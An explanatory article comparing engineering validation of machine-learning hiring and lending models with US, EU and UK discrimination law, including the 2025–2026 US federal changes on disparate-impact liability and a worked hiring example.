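# Engineering Review and Legal Review of Machine-Learning Systems

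## What engineers and lawyers each test

Employers, lenders and landlords use machine-learning models to sort applicants for interviews, loans and tenancies. A machine-learning model is a statistical rule that a computer derives from past cases, rather than a set of rules written by a programmer. Data scientists and lawyers both check these models, often separately. In an engineering review, data scientists measure how well the model predicts new cases, how stable it is and how often it errs for different groups. In a legal review, lawyers assess whether building or using the model breaks the law. The relevant law in hiring, credit and housing is largely discrimination law, which forbids treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. It also forbids some practices that harm a protected group without good reason.

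Both reviews compare groups, and people loosely report the result of either one as "fair" or "unbiased", but the reviews test different things. An engineer tests the model's predictions, for example whether a hiring model is accurate and whether it misses as many good candidates among men as among women. A lawyer assesses whether the employer may lawfully use the model, which depends on further facts, such as why the employer chose it, what the job requires and what alternatives the employer had.

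### The engineering review

A hypothetical employer wants a computer to do the first screening of job applications. It has files on past applicants, each labeled "qualified" or "not qualified". Whether an applicant is qualified is the target variable, the outcome the employer wants to predict, and the label records its value for one person. The inputs include education, work history and test answers, but not sex. A learning algorithm uses these files to find which combinations of inputs tend to go with the label "qualified". The law professor Thomas Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), points out that such a model captures an association without showing its cause. Its makers can therefore know that it works without knowing why.

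Before training, the engineers split the files into training data, which they use to fit the model, and held-out data, which they set aside. A flexible model can memorise its training cases and so score almost perfectly on them while predicting badly for new people. Engineers call this overfitting. Testing the model on held-out cases reveals overfitting, provided nobody has already used those cases to choose between versions of the model. Careful teams therefore keep two held-out sets, one for choosing a version and one for the final test.

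Suppose the finished model screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose files were not used in training, and the employer has a label for each person.

| | Qualified by label | Passed | Passed and qualified | Passed, not qualified | Rejected though qualified | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (1,000) | 400 | 300 | 240 | 60 | 160 | 780 |
| Women (1,000) | 300 | 230 | 180 | 50 | 120 | 830 |
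| All (2,000) | 700 | 530 | 420 | 110 | 280 | 1,610 |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that agree with the labels, here 1,610 out of 2,000, or 80.5%. As a baseline, a rule that rejected everybody would agree with the labels 1,300 times, or 65%, because most of these applicants are not qualified. Accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, although turning away a good candidate and interviewing a weak one rarely harm the employer equally.

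The model does not itself produce a yes or a no. It gives each applicant a score, and the employer picks a cut-off. To judge the scores apart from any one cut-off, engineers use AUC, the "area under the curve". They move the cut-off from the strictest setting to the most lenient, and at each setting they plot the share of qualified applicants who pass against the share of unqualified applicants who pass. The cut-off in the example yields one point on that curve, 60% against about 8.5% (110 of 1,300). The area under the whole curve equals the probability that a randomly drawn qualified applicant outscores a randomly drawn unqualified one, with ties counting half:

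AUC = P(score of qualified > score of unqualified) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and coin-tossing has an AUC of 0.5.

Calibration is a separate property. If a score is supposed to be a probability, about 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 should turn out to be qualified. A model can rank applicants well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every score from a calibrated model would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but the probabilities would be wrong. A model that gave all 2,000 applicants a score of 0.35, the overall share of qualified people, would be calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5 and its scores wouldn't help anyone choose between applicants.

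These figures describe one sample at one moment. The employer may later change the job, or advertise in new places and attract people with different histories, so that the patterns in the training data no longer hold. Engineers call this drift. They check for it by comparing new applications with the training data and recomputing their measures as new outcomes come in.

Finally, the engineers compare errors by group. In the example, 60% of qualified men (240 of 400) and 60% of qualified women (180 of 300) pass, so the model misses 40% of the qualified people in each group. The rate at which it wrongly passes unqualified people differs slightly, at 10% for men and about 7% for women. A number that compares outcomes or errors between groups is a fairness metric. A team that reports "equal error rates" has usually picked one of several such metrics.

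The team does all this work to decide whether the model is fit to deploy. No single pass mark applies to every system. An accuracy of 80.5% might be welcome in a first screen that recruiters double-check but unacceptable in a system that nobody checks. The team compares the result with the process the model would replace, and it can always send the model back for more work.

### Model risk guidance for banks

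Practice varies from firm to firm, but US regulators have put the engineering review for banks in writing. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), describes model risk as the danger of acting on outputs that are wrong or that the bank misuses, so a sound model used in the wrong setting is also a risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a third bank supervisor, adopted the text in 2017, and its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) sets it out at length.

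Validation, the regulators' word for checking a model, has three parts under that text. To judge conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the design, the data and the choice of variables, and make small changes to the inputs to see whether the outputs change sharply. Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes live and covers changes in products, clients and markets. It also covers overrides, in which staff ignore or reverse the model's output; a high rate of overrides often means that the model needs revision. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what later happened. It includes back-testing, which uses data from a period the developers did not draw on. The FDIC text states that good results on a holdout sample do not replace back-testing, which is sensible because cases held out from the same years as the training data reflect the same economic conditions.

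The regulators also wanted "effective challenge" from people with the skill to find faults, no stake in the model's approval and enough standing to force changes. If validators find serious deficiencies, the bank should withhold the model or tightly limit its use until they are fixed, and should reject the model if they are too severe to fix.

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Regulators had begun to relax it in 2025, when the Federal Reserve dropped reputational risk from its bank examinations and the OCC told community banks that the guidance did not oblige them to validate models every year. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the same three parts of validation but narrows model risk to adverse financial consequences. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary predictive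 models but excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The guidance is unenforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, whose appendix had covered both compliance and financial safety. In the 2026 bulletin, the OCC promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported on another OCC framework, for examiners who review banks' use of "super intelligence", the agency's term for AI. That framework also adds no new expectations for banks.

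Neither the 2011 text nor its successor contains a test for effects on protected groups. The 2011 text lists "discriminatory power" among the qualities of a good model, but it uses the term in the statistical sense of an ability to rank risks, which is roughly what AUC measures. A bank could follow either version in full without learning whether its lending model unlawfully harms women. Its duty not to discriminate in lending comes from other law, mainly the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974.

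### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law has two main theories of liability. Courts developed both in employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and versions of both exist in credit and housing law.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. European lawyers call this direct discrimination. Most employers don't admit that they rejected a woman because of her sex, so the court has to infer the reason. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes one common framework. The applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected class, that she was qualified, that the employer turned her down, and that the job then stayed open or went to someone outside the class. The employer must then give a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason, and the applicant has to prove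 that this reason is a pretext. The underlying question is whether her sex caused the decision, meaning whether the employer would have decided differently if her sex had been different and everything else the same. Nachbar notes that a rule that never mentions sex can still be disparate treatment if the employer adopted it intending to discriminate.

Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral practice, and it requires no proof of intent. Its nearest European counterpart is indirect discrimination. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. In the 1950s the company confined black workers at its Dan River power station in North Carolina to the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job anywhere else in the plant. In 1955 the company began to require a high-school diploma for the other departments.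 On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two general aptitude tests, with the pass mark set at the median for high-school graduates. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 18% of black men. For the tests, the Court cited a federal finding that 58% of white people and 6% of black people had passed a set that included these two.

The lower courts found no intention to discriminate behind the diploma and test requirements and let them stand. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Chief Justice Burger wrote that "the touchstone is business necessity", and the company had not shown any. It had adopted both requirements without meaningful study of how they related to the work, on a general belief that they would improve the workforce. Employees who had neither finished high school nor taken the tests were doing the same jobs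 satisfactorily and making progress in them. The Court rejected the two tests, which were established products, because nobody had shown that what they measured related to the work of a power station. Its reasoning did not depend on whether they measured general ability well.

Later cases and statutes turned *Griggs* into a test with three steps. For employment it runs as follows.

| Step | Who bears the burden | What that party must show | In the hiring example |
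|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Plaintiff | A specific practice produces a sufficient difference in selection rates | The screen passes 30% of men and 23% of women |
| Business necessity | Employer | The practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity" | Passing the screen goes with doing this job well |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Plaintiff | Another practice would serve the employer's aims with a smaller disparity | A different model, cut-off or procedure |

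The first step has no fixed threshold. Dividing 23% by 30% gives an impact ratio of about 0.77, slightly below the four-fifths rule of thumb in federal guidelines, but courts do not treat that rule as a strict limit.

The Supreme Court and Congress have disagreed about who bears the burden of proof at the second step. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court reduced the employer's burden to producing some evidence of a justification. Congress overturned that part of the ruling in 1991 and put the burden of proof back on the employer, but did not specify how closely a practice must relate to the job. Nachbar observes that the opinion in *Griggs* had used both "necessity" and a looser relation to job performance, and that Congress revived the standard without resolving this ambiguity.

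Step three returns the burden to the rejected applicant, the party least able to meet it. Applicants seldom know enough about how a business works to propose a better way for it to hire.

### How the two reviews differ

An engineer tests a model, while a lawyer examines the practice it is part of, including the cut-off, the pool of applicants and whatever recruiters do with the result. Nachbar gives the example of a lender that grants mortgages only to applicants with credit scores above 700. If that policy is unlawful, it is unlawful whether a clerk or a computer applies it. Engineering review can cover use as well, since the bank regulators told reviewers to look at how a bank uses its models. But by misuse they meant using a model where it does not work, and a model can work well where its use is illegal. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* explains that a plaintiff's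 duty to name a specific practice developed when most disputes concerned written tests. With a model that combines many inputs, it is unclear whether the plaintiff should name the whole model, one input or something in between.

Engineers and lawyers also apply different standards. An engineer works with scores, which can always improve. An accuracy of 82% is better than 80.5%, and a smaller gap between groups is better than a larger one. Nachbar argues that legal rules generally don't require this kind of continual improvement. He borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a side constraint, a rule that limits how people pursue a goal without becoming the goal itself. Farming, for example, exists to produce food. Society may require farmers to meet certain standards of fairness while they produce it, but nobody expects them to maximise fairness. If they had to, fairness would displace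 food production, because the constraint outranks the goal. On this account, discrimination law sets a threshold for hiring or lending, and an employer or lender that meets it has no further obligation under that law.

Much in the three-step test supports Nachbar. The disparity starts the case, but attention then shifts mostly to the employer's reasons. Courts do not weigh the harm to the group against the benefit to the business. Nachbar found exceptions, including a 1995 Florida decision that recited a balancing test, but even that court accepted the city's promotion exam without balancing anything. A data scientist who combines accuracy and group disparity into one score and looks for the best trade-off is therefore computing something that no step of the legal test requires.

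The account fits step three less well. An employer that has proved business necessity can still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would have served it, so whether it has cleared the threshold depends partly on what else was available, which starts to resemble a comparison of scores. Nachbar answers that the employer's goals stay paramount, because an alternative counts only if it achieves them. That is right, but it leaves open how closely the alternative must match the original. This matters a lot in machine learning, where a team can easily produce many candidate models. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* argues that work on algorithmic fairness should go beyond meeting the legal threshold, partly because the legal process leaves so much inequality untouched.

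Someone inside the organisation, such as a model owner, a validation team or senior management, makes the final decision in an engineering review. A court decides a lawsuit based on what the two opposing parties present, and it requires the plaintiff to prove that their claim is "more likely than not" true. The outcome of a lawsuit therefore depends on who had to prove what and whether they had the evidence.

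Engineers test a model before launch and keep testing it afterwards, whereas legal action normally begins only after somebody has been harmed. The victim usually has to start it, though government agencies can bring some cases themselves. Federal agencies have pulled back from disparate impact since 2025. No US regulator approves hiring practices in advance the way regulators approve drugs. A lawyer can review a model before launch, but she has to predict what a court would find. A clean litigation record is weak evidence for her, because many victims never learn how an employer reached its decision and few who sue succeed. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* quotes the legal scholar Katie Eyer, who reports that of every 100 discrimination plaintiffs who litigate to a conclusion, only 4 obtain any relief.

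### Four tempting inferences

Suppose the engineers in the hiring example report that the model never received anyone's sex, is right 80.5% of the time, passes 60% of the qualified applicants in each group, and did better than every other version they tried. A manager could easily draw four legal conclusions from these results.

1. *Sex is not an input, so there is no disparate treatment.* The employer can produce the list of inputs, and nobody wrote a rule about women.
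2. *Error rates match, so there is no disparate impact.* A qualified woman has the same chance of passing as a qualified man. The 30% and 23% who pass overall then seem to reflect only the different numbers of qualified people in each group, as the labels record them.
3. *The model is accurate, so it is justified.* Duke Power had no study connecting its tests to the job, whereas this employer has measured its model on 2,000 people.
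4. *It is the best model found, so no alternative exists.* The engineers compared candidates on held-out data and kept the winner, and any other choice would have meant accepting more mistakes.

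## Which discrimination law applies to a model

Which law governs the decision partly determines whether the manager's four conclusions hold. Suppose a bank uses one model for both mortgages and car loans, and the engineers' tests show that the approval rate is lower for black applicants than for white applicants, by the same margin for both products. Nobody at the bank intended this. A black applicant denied a mortgage can sue for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act of 1968. One denied a car loan has to rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or on state law, and since July 2026 the federal credit rules have stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover unintended effects.

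### Who makes the law in the United States

Congress writes the statutes, and courts decide what they mean. Federal agencies add rules and guidelines, and they choose which cases to pursue. Nearly all the changes since 2025 have come from the agencies and the White House. These changes matter to anyone who expects a regulator to investigate them, but judges do not have to accept an agency's reading of a statute. The Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes in *Loper Bright* (2024).

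Disparate impact has a firmer footing in some areas than in others.

| Area | Main federal statute | Basis for disparate-impact claims | Federal agencies' position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Title VII | *Griggs*, and the statute's own text since 1991 | No longer pursue such claims |
| Housing and mortgages | Fair Housing Act | A Supreme Court ruling of 2015 | Proposed in January to repeal the regulation |
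| Other credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A regulation of 1977 and lower-court rulings | Removed the regulation's wording in July |

Credit was the easiest area to change because an agency can repeal its own regulation but cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court.

The campaign began with Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025. The order commits the government to eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump told every agency to give low priority to enforcing such liability, and gave the Attorney General and other officials 45 days to review pending cases that relied on it. He also asked the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose it. He argued mainly that companies will balance their decisions by race if unequal results can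 get them sued. The order did not change Title VII or the other statutes, which a president cannot amend.

### The credit rule

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. From 1977 the regulation stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", lenders' and their lawyers' term for disparate impact in credit. The CFPB removed that statement in a rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an advocacy group's guide for consumer lawyers, sets the old and new wording side by side.

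Under the one exception in the official commentary, a lender can still break the Act if it designs or applies a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people on that basis. A lender that picked postcodes to avoid black borrowers would still be liable, but under the new wording it would not be liable if a learning algorithm found the same pattern without anybody intending it.

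The CFPB based its reading on the text of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. The National Consumer Law Center replies that congressional committees cited *Griggs* when they considered the Act in the 1970s, and that regulators and courts had accepted the effects test for fifty years. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), but it relied on words in the Fair Housing Act that refer to the consequences of an action. The credit statute has no equivalent phrase. However, the Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows disparate-impact claims, and a borrower can still ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading.

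A lawsuit also challenges the rule directly. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) reports that two non-profit groups and two companies sued in the federal district court in Washington on 27 May 2026. The non-profits are the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy. The companies are BLDS, which carries out statistical analysis for banks and government bodies, and SolasAI, which develops software. The plaintiffs argue that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the CFPB did not properly answer the more than 60,000 comments it received, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. They did not at first ask the court to suspend the rule while the case ran. If they win, the court could set the rule aside and restore the old wording.

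The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, home-equity loans and loans for home repairs. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to repeal its regulation on disparate impact. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling allowing disparate-impact claims interprets the Act itself, so people could still bring these claims after a repeal, but the department's account of how to prove them would be gone.

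### The Justice Department's opinion on hiring

In hiring, the agencies had to work with a statute, Title VII, that explicitly covers disparate impact. Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, asked the Justice Department whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, answered on 9 June 2026 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the EEOC's approach was unconstitutional and proposed a narrower reading of the statute.

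The Office starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which restrains government from treating people differently by race but does not promise equal results. Government also may not push private companies into doing what it cannot do itself. The Office argues that almost every hiring process disadvantages some protected group. If an employer can be liable for unequal results alone, its safest course is to adjust its decisions by race until the results are close enough to equal. The Office concludes that the statute, as the EEOC reads it, pressures employers to discriminate.

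Courts try to read a statute in a way that keeps it constitutional, and the Office did the same. On its reading, disparate impact is only a way of detecting practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination. It borrowed this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting districts. Three limits on claims follow:

- **Justification.** The employer need only show that the practice is a reasonable or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. The Office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are related to the job.
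- **Cause.** The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
- **Alternatives.** The plaintiff must prove that another practice would have less impact and work equally well, with cost taken into account. If its cost or effectiveness is open to reasonable debate, the employer wins.

These limits would make the hiring example easy for the employer to defend. Its model agrees with the labels 80.5% of the time, which is surely enough to count as a reasonable way to screen applicants. The rejected woman would have to prove that some other model was just as good and no more expensive.

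*Griggs* is the hardest precedent for the Office. The Office now presumes that diploma requirements and aptitude tests are job-related, but Duke Power failed to justify either in that case. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, yet the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The Office answers that the finding about intent was controversial, since the company had segregated its jobs and introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect. The Office describes the facts fairly, but the Court did not decide the case on that ground.

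Former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on 1 July, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarises in its bulletin *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The officials point out that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which is language about effects. They object that the Office relied on a concurrence that Justice Scalia wrote alone in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about a fire department's promotion exam, and that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing districts. They also found no evidence in the opinion that employers respond to the law by making race-based decisions. On AI, they call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated systems for unjustified barriers, and warn that the opinion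 would let employers use screening tools without validating them.

The former officials have the stronger argument about current law, because a presumption in the employer's favour largely cancels the burden of proof that Congress put back on employers in 1991. The constitutional question is more open. In *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. Lawyers and scholars interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

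The opinion does not address the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims since 2005. Its constitutional argument is mostly about race. Courts review government distinctions by sex less strictly than distinctions by race, so the argument is weaker against a claim like the one in the hiring example. The three limits would apply to both kinds of claim.

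The Department of Justice announced in its press release *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* that businesses could use job-related tests without fear of violating Title VII merely because groups get different results. The department cannot guarantee this, because a judge hearing a private lawsuit is free to ignore its opinion. The opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains.

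### The status of the Uniform Guidelines

The opinion also condemned the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. They contain the four-fifths rule for comparing selection rates and detailed standards for validating a hiring test. The Office noted in June 2026 that the Guidelines were still in effect.

The EEOC is moving to rescind them in two steps. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned to rescind the interpretive part by a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. The record-keeping part must go through public comment first. In October, the EEOC sent the rescission to the White House for review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described this step as bringing the agency close to withdrawal. No report of a completed rescission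 had appeared by early December 2026. Dates on a regulatory agenda often slip, so the Federal Register is a more reliable guide for employers than the timetable.

OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already issued an interim rule that removes references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC voted on 28 October to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records in hiring, with immediate effect. That guidance is separate from the Guidelines, and its withdrawal does not determine what happens to them.

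Withdrawal would hurt some employers. The Guidelines gave them an officially approved way to prove that a test was related to the job, and courts had long accepted it. Without the Guidelines, an employer sued by an applicant would still have to prove business necessity, but with less official help. The National Law Review adds that courts may still treat the validation principles as persuasive, because they rest on decades of research and precedent. An employer that discards its validation records could therefore need them later.

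### Private claims and state law

A rejected applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII. She must first file a charge with the EEOC, but she does not need the agency to agree with her. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026), an advocacy group's guide, stresses that only Congress can change the statute and that courts remain bound by precedent. In practice, though, she has lost the EEOC's support, which matters because the agency can demand a company's records on all its applicants, while one applicant usually knows only that she did not get the job.

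Timing also limits how much the federal retreat helps employers. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises companies on employment, told Bloomberg Government that many decisions made now are unlikely to reach litigation before Trump leaves office. Nevertheless, labour economists in the same report had seen fewer new clients asking for broad audits of pay, promotion and screening.

State law varies more than federal law, and some states have written rules specifically for automated decisions.

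- **New Jersey.** The state's Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate-impact rules in December 2025 under the Law Against Discrimination. They cover employment, housing and credit, and they deal expressly with automated hiring tools.
- **California.** Regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Whether an employer tested for bias, and how well, can count as evidence for or against it.
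- **Illinois.** Since January 2026 an employer violates the state's Human Rights Act if it uses AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring. The Act also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for such groups.
- **Colorado.** An AI act of 2024 was to require reasonable care against discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact. The legislature postponed its start to 30 June 2026, and the governor and industry pressed for further changes, so employers there need to check the current text.
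- **Texas.** The state's AI act, in force since January 2026, forbids AI systems built or used with intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce it. The Texas Labor Code, however, separately allows disparate-impact claims against employers.

Texas is an example of why a lawyer has to read more than the statute with "AI" in its title. An employer that read only the AI act would conclude that a model's discriminatory effects do not matter in Texas, which is incorrect for hiring.

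In credit, state law matters more now that the federal rule is gone. The National Consumer Law Center lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may violate state law. A lender that uses one model nationwide therefore has reason to test it against the law of the strictest state where it operates. In his order, Trump instructed the Attorney General to look for conflicts with federal law that could override such statutes, but the instruction does not itself override them.

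### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

The European Union sets minimum standards through directives, which each member state turns into national law. The main equality directives cover race in employment, credit and housing, but they cover age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only in employment and related areas. A tenant-screening model that disadvantages older people may therefore break a country's national law without breaching these directives. Since 20 November 2026, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 has also barred discrimination in the conditions for granting consumer credit on any ground listed in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age. Britain has left the EU but kept the same basic structure in its Equality Act 2010, which brings the protected characteristics into one statute.

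Direct discrimination, the counterpart of disparate treatment, requires a comparison with someone in a similar situation but not a wish to harm anyone. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council wanted to help pensioners, so it gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Britain's highest court still found direct sex discrimination, because a 61-year-old man had to pay when his wife did not, and the only reason was his sex.

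An employer usually cannot justify direct discrimination by showing that it is useful. The law allows narrow exceptions, such as a job that requires a person of a particular sex, and some forms of positive action. An employer may also justify direct age discrimination if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. For other characteristics, a model's accuracy is no defence once a court finds that the model discriminates directly.

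Indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, requires a practice that puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage". The directives also cover practices that *would* put a group at a disadvantage, so a claimant need not wait for years of data. To justify the practice, the employer must show that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. European lawyers call this test proportionality. For a hiring model, a court would ask whether the employer has a real need for the screen, whether the screen serves that need, and whether a less harmful method would meet it.

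The European proportionality test can go further than the American test. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had tried to prevent tampering by placing meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, while elsewhere it placed them where people could read them. The EU's Court of Justice told the national court that even if no other method worked as well, it still had to consider whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to the company's aim. American courts do not normally weigh harm against benefit. Plotting a model's accuracy against group disparity is closer to the European test than to the American one, although no European court has set how much disparity a given gain in accuracy can justify.

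### *Essop v Home Office*

The British case most relevant to opaque models concerned a general skills test that the Home office, Britain's interior ministry, required some staff to pass before they could be promoted. A 2010 report found that black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. Nobody could explain these differences, which American law would express as impact ratios of about 0.40 and 0.37.

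The Court of Appeal held that the claimants had to show why the test disadvantaged their group. In 2017 the Supreme Court disagreed. Lady Hale explained that the Equality Act requires claimants to show that the practice caused the disadvantage, but has never required them to show why it did. The reason may lie in social conditions that the employer does not control. Each claimant also had to show that he or she had suffered the same disadvantage as the group, which here meant failing the test. The employer could argue that a claimant had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing, or it could justify the test.

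The ruling in *Essop* suits claims about machine learning because a woman whom the model rejected would not have to work out which combination of inputs lowered women's scores. She would have to show that the screen put women at a disadvantage and that it had rejected her. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, a plaintiff must prove that outside factors did not cause the disparity, whereas the claimants in *Essop* could succeed even if outside factors explained it. The rejected woman would still need the pass rates, which the ruling does not oblige an employer to publish.

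### Why Europeans doubt that a metric can settle the matter

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, examines how the Court of Justice and national courts decide discrimination cases. It finds no consistent threshold for how large a disadvantage must be. Judges choose the comparison group, the relevant population and the kind of evidence case by case, and often rely on common sense rather than statistics. The paper concludes that engineers cannot write the European test into software as a fixed rule. It proposes a standard statistic that courts could use as a starting point, with the judge still deciding what it means.

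In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), Hilde Weerts, Raphaële Xenidis and colleagues compare common fairness metrics with the legal tests and argue that no value of any metric guarantees compliance. A metric can show that two groups fare differently, but not whether their situations are comparable or whether the difference is justified. In the hiring example, equal error rates would be useful evidence for the employer, but a court could still ask whether "qualified" men and women were the right groups to compare.

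This leaves employers without a target before launch. Much of this problem exists under American law too, since the four-fifths rule was never a strict limit. Under both papers' approaches, engineers still have plenty of measuring to do, because a court needs those measurements to judge a disadvantage.

The answers to the main questions about the hiring model follow. State law may raise other questions, and the EU AI Act imposes separate duties on providers and users of hiring systems.

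| Issue | Title VII in court | Federal agencies after June 2026 | EU law | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Did the employer reject her because of her sex? | The same | Did it treat her less favourably because of her sex, whatever its motive? | The same as EU law |
| Gap of 30% and 23% | Did the screen cause a large enough disparity? | Did the screen, and not outside factors, cause it, and does it suggest intent? | Does the screen put women at a particular disadvantage? | Does it do so, and did she suffer that disadvantage? |
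| Justification | Can the employer prove job-relatedness and business necessity? | Does the screen reasonably serve a valid purpose? | Is it an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim? | Is it a proportionate means to a legitimate aim? |
| Alternatives | Can she show one that the employer refused to adopt? | Can she prove one that is equally effective, cost included? | Can the employer show that no less harmful means would do? | The same as EU law |

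## Leaving out race or sex, and correcting for them

The manager's first conclusion was that a model cannot treat women worse because of their sex if sex is not one of its inputs. Leaving sex out does avoid the most obvious kind of disparate treatment. An employer that used sex as an input would judge individuals by it, and better accuracy would not excuse that. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer made women pay more than men towards their pensions because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistic but still found sex discrimination, because Title VII protects individuals and many women do not live as long as the average man.

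However, a model can sort people largely by sex without receiving it, if its other inputs carry the same information.

### How other inputs reveal sex or race

An input that carries information about sex is a proxy for it. A strong proxy is easy to spot, but many weak ones can add up to the same thing. Suppose an application contains 100 yes-or-no details, such as hobbies, past employers and choices of words, and each applies to 60% of women and 40% of men. A single detail is a poor guide to anyone's sex. But a typical woman has 60 of the details and lacks 40. If the details are independent within each sex, and the pool has equal numbers of men and women, each detail she has multiplies the odds that she is a woman by 1.5, and each one she lacks divides them by 1.5:

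odds = 1.5⁶⁰ ÷ 1.5⁴⁰ = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 to 1

Real inputs overlap, so the true odds would be lower, but a large file can still reveal most people's sex. If past recruiters marked women down, the learning algorithm will associate details common among women with the label "not qualified", even though identifying sex is not its objective.

Amazon's experimental résumé tool is the best-known case. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the model did not distinguish between male and female applicants, but it marked down résumés that mentioned women's colleges because Amazon had hired few engineers from them. Reuters reported in 2018 that the model was trained on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and that it also marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Engineers neutralised those terms but could not rule out the model penalising other terms, and Amazon disbanded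 the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

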